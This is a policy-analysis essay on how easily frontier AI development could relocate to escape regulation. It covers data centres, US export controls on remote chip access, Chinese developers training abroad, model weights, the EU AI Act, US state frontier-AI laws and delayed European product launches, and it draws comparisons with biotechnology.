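Clusters (groups of related companies in one place) can hide the effect of rules. In *Agglomeration Effects in Foreign Direct Investment and the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, Wagner and Timmins (2008) studied German manufacturers' foreign investments and showed that ignoring the benefits of investing near other foreign companies can make strict rules appear not to deter investment. Suppose a strict country has a large chemical cluster and a lax one has none. Companies may keep investing in the strict country because the cluster's benefits to them exceed the cost of complying with its rules. So the fact that research stays in a country doesn't prove that the country's rules are little burden.

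The same ties can keep research abroad once a company has built a laboratory there, as Bayer's stayed in America after Germany loosened its law. American stem cell research, by contrast, recovered with most of its scientists still in the country. Research that stays in the country during a restriction can grow again, but loosening a rule may do little to bring back laboratories that companies have already built elsewhere. That conclusion depends heavily on the German companies, because no other European case has yet had a comparable loosening and enough time afterwards to see whether laboratories return.

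## How easily can frontier AI development move?

Clinical trials were the easiest kind of European research to move, because sponsors don't own the hospitals where the trials run. Frontier AI development, which produces the most capable general-purpose models, looks even more mobile. It needs no patients or crop fields, and an engineer in one country can start a training run on computers in another. But those computers fill some of the largest industrial sites in the world. How quickly a developer could leave a country with strict rules depends on the developer's computing power (compute), staff, money and existing models.

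### Data centres

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips that work in parallel, usually in one data centre or several linked ones. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment. In November 2026 the largest was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with the 800 megawatts or so that the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. About one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the three is uncertain.

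All three sites are in the United States, as are the five sites with the largest planned capacity. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. If the same percentages apply to that total, the United States has about 12.3 million, China 1.7 million and the rest of the world 3.1 million.

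Companies can build such sites quickly by the standards of heavy industry. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and smaller ones can take less time. But Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would multiply it about elevenfold in two years. A developer that stopped training while it built a new site abroad would fall far behind, so it would more likely keep its American site and add a foreign one. That would be diversion, as when the German drug companies opened American laboratories.

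A large site also costs far more than a laboratory. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a 473-megawatt data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with a capital cost of $17.9 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, a replacement for New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion, more than 450 times what BASF spent on its building in Worcester, without adjusting for inflation. Chips probably account for much of this cost, and the owner could ship them abroad, but not the building or the power supply.

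Most frontier developers, however, do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A developer that rents computing power can leave without selling a data centre, just as a drug company can stop using a hospital.

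OpenAI would find it harder to leave because it has so much at stake in sites such as Abilene. Its Stargate programme, a joint venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, has planned about seven gigawatts of data centres at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

A developer that needed to move quickly could not wait for a new site to be built, so it would look for existing chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories use less than half of all compute, though their share may grow within a few years. Finding enough of the rest in one place would be difficult. Ordering new chips would also be slow, since Nvidia's B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

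### How Chinese developers trained their models abroad

Chinese companies have already tried moving their training to other countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years it mainly controlled where companies shipped them. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes an investor's example in which Nvidia chips stay legally in Johor while a customer in Shenzhen logs in to use them.

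At first some companies carried data abroad by hand. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard disks in a suitcase, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese AI industry's migration. The disks held 80 terabytes. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and colleagues in Beijing had begun preparing eight weeks earlier. Companies later stopped flying staff out and rented data centres in South-East Asia and northern Europe remotely.

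The largest Chinese technology companies did the same on a bigger scale. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after the US tightened its chip export controls in April 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechSpot. ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, people in the industry call the practice "train abroad, run at home". Training needs the best chips, while a finished model can answer users' questions on weaker ones in China.

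Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about two million. Chinese companies may therefore have had about half as much compute abroad as at home. This ratio is very rough because the two estimates refer to different dates and use different methods.

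Chinese AI companies moved much of their training abroad within about a year, but their headquarters, most of their engineers and most of their customers stayed in China. They moved to get access to chips, not to escape safety rules at home. They could move that fast only because others had spent years building data centres. According to Huxiu, Johor's data centres used 10 megawatts in 2021 and 900 in 2025. Some of that growth was a response to Chinese demand, so a destination can develop within a few years if enough customers want one.

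Remote training also has practical drawbacks. Tom's Hardware lists limited chip allocations, long-distance communication delays, less freedom to adapt the machines and sometimes queues, but notes that a developer who can rent enough chips in one place may train without much trouble.

### The American rule of November 2026

The US government closed this route on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the restrictions on chip shipments (BIS 2026). In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat remote access to a chip like its export, but the Senate had not passed it.

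Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power, at one site or across linked sites. Huxiu equates that with about 750 H100 chips. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia were 48 times as many, and each was more powerful than an H100. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

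Chinese developers expect the rule to slow them down. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, now releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has also reportedly given up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Another developer, Z.AI, may delay the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027, partly because of the rule. These are early reports that outsiders cannot yet check, and the companies might have reasons to exaggerate or understate the harm.

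Some of the work can return to China. DeepSeek, which trains its models there, completed the later stages of training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Moonshot is right about the delay, the rule will mostly postpone or cancel training rather than move it elsewhere.

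The Asian data centres stayed where they were, and Stan reports that their operators were trying to sell capacity meant for Chinese customers to buyers in the United States and Western Europe. The hourly rent for a B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but it was still 58% higher than a year before. So far the owners seem to have lost much less than their Chinese customers.

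This rule depends on who uses the chips, so it is neither location-based nor a market-access rule. BIS had already confirmed in May that its licence requirement for chip exports covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law (2026). A Chinese developer therefore cannot escape American export controls through a foreign subsidiary, the way Hoechst could escape Hesse's politicians through its French one. Few governments could enforce such a rule, but the American government can because its controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones.

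### Where could an American or European developer go?

Export controls restrict American developers less than Chinese ones, but they still limit where American developers can move. China is effectively closed, since a company that moved there would lose access to most of the world's best chips. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts buyers with American headquarters. An American developer can therefore build in Malaysia without such a licence, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape a law at home.

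European start-ups often moved their headquarters to America and kept their laboratories at home. An American AI developer would have more reason to do the reverse, keeping its headquarters at home and putting some of its data centres abroad. Any American law that applied to companies headquartered in the United States would still cover it.

The rule does not add such requirements for Western Europe, Japan or Australia, where the problem is capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's compute in 2031, China 15% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, which leaves the United States with roughly 69%. Moonshot looked for capacity in European data centres too, mainly to run its models rather than train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

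A European developer moving to America faces none of these obstacles. It could rent chips in Texas and keep its engineers in Paris. Moving frontier development into the United States is much easier than moving it out, so strict rules could drive training out of Europe more easily than out of America.

Companies cannot count on the present export controls lasting. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. Industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. A company planning a data centre in Malaysia has to allow for several such changes during the building's life. This uncertainty may keep AI developers at home, just as unpredictable permits may have driven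 German drug companies abroad in the 1980s.

### Researchers

The core team that trains a frontier model probably numbers in the hundreds, about the size of BASF's centre in Worcester, although the companies that employ such teams have thousands of staff. A determined company could recruit or transfer that many people within a year if they were willing to move and could get visas.

Leading AI researchers already work mainly in the United States and China. The two countries are well ahead in a count by The Economist, based on papers at the NeurIPS conference and reproduced in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The count records where researchers work but not where they trained, so it doesn't measure how many have moved. China's large number could consist mostly of people who never left or mostly of people who returned, which would have quite different implications for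 mobility.

Visa rules can discourage or encourage moving work abroad. Many researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, and an American company that wanted to move to Britain or Canada would need permits for most of its staff. But Glennon found that limits on American visas lead companies, especially the most international ones, to move some hiring abroad. AI companies might do the same, because someone in a London office can use chips in Indiana, while a laboratory researcher who needs cell cultures and special equipment can do less from a distance.

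Moving whole teams is harder. An AI developer that left half its team behind would probably have the same trouble Bayer had with its scattered American units, even if everyone could open the same files.

AI models already write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. If 50 people with AI agents can do what 500 did before, a developer has fewer people to move. But the agents run on chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists research as one of the main uses of developers' compute, along with training and serving customers. As agents take over more of the research, it depends more on data centres, most of which are in the United States.

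Regulators would also have to define where AI research takes place. If a law applied only where staff work, a company could move them to an office abroad and keep using its old data centre. If it applied only where the chips are, the company could leave its staff in place and rent chips elsewhere, as the Chinese developers did.

### Investors

Investors put $285.9 billion of private money into American AI companies in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reproduced by the website *US vs China*. Those figures exclude most of the spending on data centres. Quartz reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent $413 billion on capital investment that year, 84% more than in 2024.

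An investor can buy shares in a foreign company within days, so a developer that moved abroad would not necessarily lose its shareholders. American AI companies already receive foreign money, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf states. But some of the most important investors are tied to particular places. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three supply compute from their own data centres. They have little reason to finance a move that would leave those data centres with fewer customers.

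American AI developers already have the capital and customers that drew European start-ups to America, so money is mostly a reason for them to stay. It gives European developers another reason to leave.

Funding for new projects can stop faster than any other input. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Within days of the American rule, lenders were reassessing the risks, and Huxiu reported that some projects in South-East Asia had lost access to their loans. Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*), so lenders had good reason to doubt that half-built sites would find tenants.

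### Model weights and know-how

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes and would fit on five of the sixty disks that the four engineers carried to Kuala Lumpur. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in about 75 minutes.

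The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed that requirement too. A director of the data centre company GDS told Asia Times that American chip controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models. Models also move from China to the United States, where data centres full of American chips run Chinese models for customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

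Some of a model's abilities can spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and finds increasingly sophisticated use of distillation. American developers can make distillation harder. GLM-5.5 was delayed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their safeguards against it. Methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

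For a government worried about a dangerous model, copying is a bigger problem than relocation. If a developer sends the weights abroad before a ban takes effect, the ban can stop further training at home but can't remove the copy abroad. Biotechnology was different, because closing a gene technology laboratory in Frankfurt did not leave a finished drug in another country.

### Is AI "unusually mobile"?

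The inputs to AI development differ more from each other in how easily they move than AI as a whole differs from biotechnology, though people who call AI unusually mobile usually mean the whole industry. The table compares each input with its closest biotechnology counterpart. The times are rough estimates.

| AI input | Time to move | Biotechnology counterpart | Which is easier to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
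| Rented compute | Days to months, if chips are free and licences allow it | Patients and hospitals in a clinical trial | Compute |
| A gigawatt data centre | Cannot move; a new one takes up to two years | Field site for a modified crop | Field site |
| Research team | Months to a year, if visas allow it | Laboratory staff | About equal |
| Money for new projects | Days | Venture capital | About equal |
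| Model weights | Hours | Regulatory dossier (the test results a company submits for approval) | Weights |

Compute is easier to replace than patients. A chip in Norway does the same calculation as one in Texas, whereas a trial needs prepared hospitals and people with the right disease. Few European trials seem to have moved abroad, but patients were not the only thing keeping them in Europe. A developer that can rent chips anywhere might stay at home for similar reasons, such as its staff, customers and existing contracts.

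The table overstates how much easier it is to move field trials than data centres. A breeder can rent a plot of less than half a hectare almost anywhere, while a large data centre needs as much electricity as a city. But a breeder must test a sugar beet for northern France in a similar climate, whereas a model trained in Indiana can serve customers in France. A developer could therefore lose access to French data centres without losing its French market.

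A company can also send a regulatory dossier abroad instantly, but the dossier has no commercial use until an authority accepts it, which can take years, as it did for BASF's potato. An AI model's weights work as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips, so they are far more mobile than anything in the European cases. But newer models will soon overtake them, and the developer needs compute again to train its next model. For that, it depends on the few places with enough chips and on the American government, which decides who may buy them.

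## Have AI and data rules moved AI companies so far?

The first laws written for frontier AI developers now apply in the EU and California, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. No developer is known to have moved its research out of any of these places to escape the laws. This is only limited evidence that such laws don't push research abroad, because they are new and mostly apply according to where a model's users are, so a developer gains little by moving a laboratory. Older European laws on data and competition have had a more visible effect by delaying the release of several AI products in Europe.

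### What the EU's AI Act applies to

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model commercially for distribution or use, whether or not it charges, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, so a free chatbot counts.

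Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that come before a model's release, except tests in real-world conditions. A company could train a model in Paris, sell it only in America and have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. A French developer that moved to Texas but kept its French customers would still have to follow all of those rules, because they depend almost entirely on where a company sells its model.

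Developers must document their models and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a company can't lower that limit by moving its headquarters.

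Copyright is the one area where the location of training could still matter. EU copyright law applies to copying done in the EU, so on its own it would give developers a reason to train elsewhere. *Recital 106*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, is meant to remove that incentive by extending the Act's copyright duty to models trained in any country. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with copyright law, which is territorial. If courts read the duty narrowly, developers would have a reason to train outside Europe even when serving European customers.

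The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Between those dates, the EU amended the Act, citing competitiveness. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained little. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

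The law also remains unclear in places. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and published the first in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

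### What the American state laws apply to

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

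The California law does not mention a developer's location. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), Baker Botts expects the state to apply it to companies that sell AI products there. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law in court, because the US Constitution restricts how far one state can regulate business in others. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words as New York's law where it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement.

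| Law | What brings a company under it | Dates | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Having an establishment in the EU, or serving people there | Since May 2018 | Both |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Market-access |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly selling or using a system in the EU | December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly market-access |
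| California SB 53 | Probably selling in California | Since January 2026 | Market-access in practice |
| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | January 2027 | Both |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing, deploying or operating a model in Illinois | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Both |

A developer that moves from Manhattan to New Jersey still has to follow New York's law as long as New Yorkers can use its models. To escape the law, it would also have to block users in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three laws reach practically every major frontier developer in the world.

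All three states require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A model that a company never releases has no customers in New York, so the state's law covers it only if the company develops or operates it there. In effect, the duty depends on where the company does that work. If a developer kept such a model on computers in Texas, a court might have to decide whether an engineer in Manhattan who uses it over the internet is operating it in New York.

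The incentive to do this is small for now. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### OpenAI's warnings about Europe and California

On 24 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). The next day the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, accused Altman of attempted "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

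The draft law did not change in those two days, so the reversal suggests that the warning was partly a bargaining position. That June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final Act does not treat them that way. The warning was also about serving customers in Europe, where OpenAI had not yet opened an office and so had no laboratory to move.

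OpenAI then opened offices in London and Dublin in 2023 and in Paris and Brussels in October 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI deepens European footprint with new hubs in Paris, Brussels* (2024). In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced its first German office, in Munich. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both looking for more office space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). In the summer of 2026, as the AI Act's model rules became enforceable, OpenAI announced an EU headquarters in Dublin and 250 new jobs over two years, in addition to about 100 existing ones.

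These offices are poor evidence about where companies do research. *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland*, from the landlord IPUT Real Estate, lists posts in sales, engineering, user support, finance, legal and other areas, but none in research. A company needs such staff wherever it has customers. European law may even have attracted some of these jobs, because a company whose European business is based in Ireland can deal mainly with the Irish data protection authority instead of a different one in each country.

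OpenAI and Anthropic both set up research offices in Zurich in 2024. Switzerland is outside the EU, so EU rules could have diverted them there, but the researchers already in Zurich are enough to explain the choice. Google had run a large research centre in the city for years, and OpenAI started its office by hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind there.

In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures before training began, including a way to shut a model down. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt companies, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so the warning was never tested.

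Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it, but industry associations did not. When he announced the law, Newsom said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Two years of debate over stricter rules had evidently not caused a mass departure of AI companies, although the figure dates from before SB 53 took effect.

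In 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits to the Californian model. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring. The Illinois law is mainly about disclosure and audits, so the endorsement doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had come to accept rules like SB 1047's. The company also benefits from one set of requirements across several states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

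### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often kept a product out of Europe for a while rather than leaving. The table lists six well-known cases, with dates from the companies' announcements. They are not a random sample, because products available in Europe from the first day didn't make the news.

| Product | First public release | Release in the EU | Delay | Law the company or a regulator named |
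|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | 1 month | None |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law for large platforms |
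| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | None |

The AI Act's model duties cannot have directly caused any of these delays, because the last delay ended four months before those duties began. When anyone named a law, it was data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. British users could use Bard and Claude from the start, although Britain had kept the EU's data protection law almost word for word. The difference seems to come from how the authorities applied the law. Ireland's authority, for instance, had asked Google for more information before Bard's launch.

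Regulators could also act after a launch. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer information about how it used personal data. OpenAI changed its product to keep a national market, as Bradford's theory of EU power would predict.

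Withholding a model from the EU can put some pressure on European companies to move. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When these models appeared that September as part of Llama 3.2, the licence excluded companies whose main place of business was in the EU, though not people who only used products built on them. A start-up could therefore build on the models if it was based in Zurich but not if it was based in Munich. The pressure was weak, though, because the French company Mistral released a similar model without that restriction in the same month.

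### What the data protection law did to young companies

GDPR has been in force much longer than the AI Act, so economists have had time to measure its effects. It gives companies a reason to leave the EU that the AI Act's model rules mostly avoid. A company established in the EU must follow GDPR for all the personal data its European establishment handles, while a company elsewhere must follow it only for the data of people in the EU. A Munich app maker with customers only in Brazil has to comply, but a Boston app maker with the same customers does not.

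Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. The first version, from 2018, reported 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU than expected from the American trend, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. A later paper by the same researchers found that investment fell more when the investor was further from the company, which suggests that foreign investors pulled back most.

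These estimates cover only the first months, and investors may have waited to see how the authorities would apply the law. American venture capital was also growing unusually fast in 2018, which widens the gap. Any money that funds switched from European to American companies counts twice in the comparison. The study tracks investment, not companies, so it can't show that any start-up moved.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The economists argue that the missing launches matter most. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving launches also removes many future successes.

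Because the store serves the whole world, the study has no group of apps unaffected by the law for comparison, and it relies heavily on timing. Google was also removing poor or abusive apps in those years, and many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Even so, the sharp fall in launches just as the law began is hard to dismiss. If the law caused it, developers mainly cancelled apps rather than moving abroad, as one would expect from a rule that covered an app's European users wherever its developer lived.

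A third study measures computing, which AI depends on, more directly. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used records from a large cloud provider and found that, after the law, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. Some of this reduction was intended, since the law bars companies from keeping personal data they don't need. But it still left European companies with less data to train models on when such data was becoming more valuable.

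The AI Act is too new for a study of this kind, so there are only projections, and they are disputed. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with Giddings' employer, projected that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The projection used cost estimates from CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS researchers objected that those costs applied only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that weren't already taking similar precautions.

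### Surveys of AI start-ups

The most quoted survey on relocation dates from December 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. The Munich organisation appliedAI and several AI associations questioned 113 European AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. Half of the start-ups thought the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU.

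That 16% is about 18 companies, and the question combined cancellation with relocation, so probably fewer were thinking of moving. The respondents were also answering about a version of the law that might have burdened them more than the final one does. A third of them expected the Act to class their products as high-risk, whereas the Commission had expected it to class 5% to 15% of AI systems that way.

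Considering a move is also normal for ambitious start-ups, since 27% of the billion-dollar companies in the Draghi report had moved their headquarters abroad before the AI Act existed. The two groups are very different, but the comparison gives little reason to think that 16% is unusually high. In later interviews, the European Investment Bank asked companies about moves they had made, and all the companies that had moved had kept their technical work in the EU.

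### Why Europe had few frontier developers before the Act

Europe lacked frontier AI developers before it had the rules blamed for driving them away. Google bought DeepMind, the leading European AI laboratory, in 2014, seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. DeepMind stayed in London, but its profits and control over its largest decisions moved to California. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include a chapter on general-purpose models, which the EU's governments and Parliament added later, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020, and a European company that decided then not to compete with it could hardly have been avoiding duties that nobody had drafted. Europe also had much less computing power and capital for such an attempt.

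In 2024 Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that many Germans had seen as their country's answer to OpenAI, gave up building large general models because of competition from much richer companies. It turned instead to helping companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business in itself.

The recent fall in Europe's count of notable new AI models is only weak evidence that AI work has moved abroad. Stanford's AI Index counted 21 such models from the EU in 2023 and three from all of Europe in 2024, the year the AI Act became law. But the American count also fell, from 61 to 40, and it should have held up better if European work had moved there. The choice of "notable" models also depends partly on judgement, and many earlier European entries were academic projects, which fell behind as training became more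 expensive.

The small number of developers also weakens the argument that the rules have not driven companies away. If a region has only two or three companies that could leave, it means little that none has. The founding of a new company while the rules were being developed is stronger evidence.

Three researchers from the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. The company announced its first funding, €105 million, on 13 June, the day before the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act with duties for general-purpose models. It announced another €385 million that December, within days of the political agreement on the final law. In September 2025, a month after the model duties began to apply, it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Its investors knew about the rules and did not make it move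 abroad.

Mistral objected to the rules, though. In 2023 it lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models, with the French government's support, and in July 2025 its chief executive joined more than 40 others in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Mistral also signed the code of practice that month, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. It later opened an office in Palo Alto, a small case of diversion. Its success shows that a serious AI company can grow in Europe under the Act, but its models have trailed the best American and Chinese ones, so Mistral is not evidence that a frontier developer can.

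The EU is also trying to attract computing power. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. This suggests that the companies didn't think the Act made training in Europe hopeless. But they were hoping for public money, and an expression of interest, like a threat to leave, commits a company to little.

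## Which lessons from biotechnology hold for AI?

European biotechnology rules mostly ended research or led companies to start new work elsewhere, and they rarely moved work already under way. AI rules could turn out differently because frontier AI meets only some of the conditions that decided the biotechnology cases, and because a dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country where its developer trained it.

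### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Companies cancelled research mainly when they lost the only market for it. BASF dropped the crops it had designed for European fields because farmers elsewhere had no use for them. A general-purpose AI model is not designed for one region, so a developer that lost its European customers would have less money for training but could sell the same model in America and Asia. Only the loss of the American market might come close to what European plant breeders lost in 1998.

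Research also went abroad more easily when another country already had the skills to do it. European AI developers have such a destination in the United States, but American developers have none, because export controls rule out China and no other country has enough chips.

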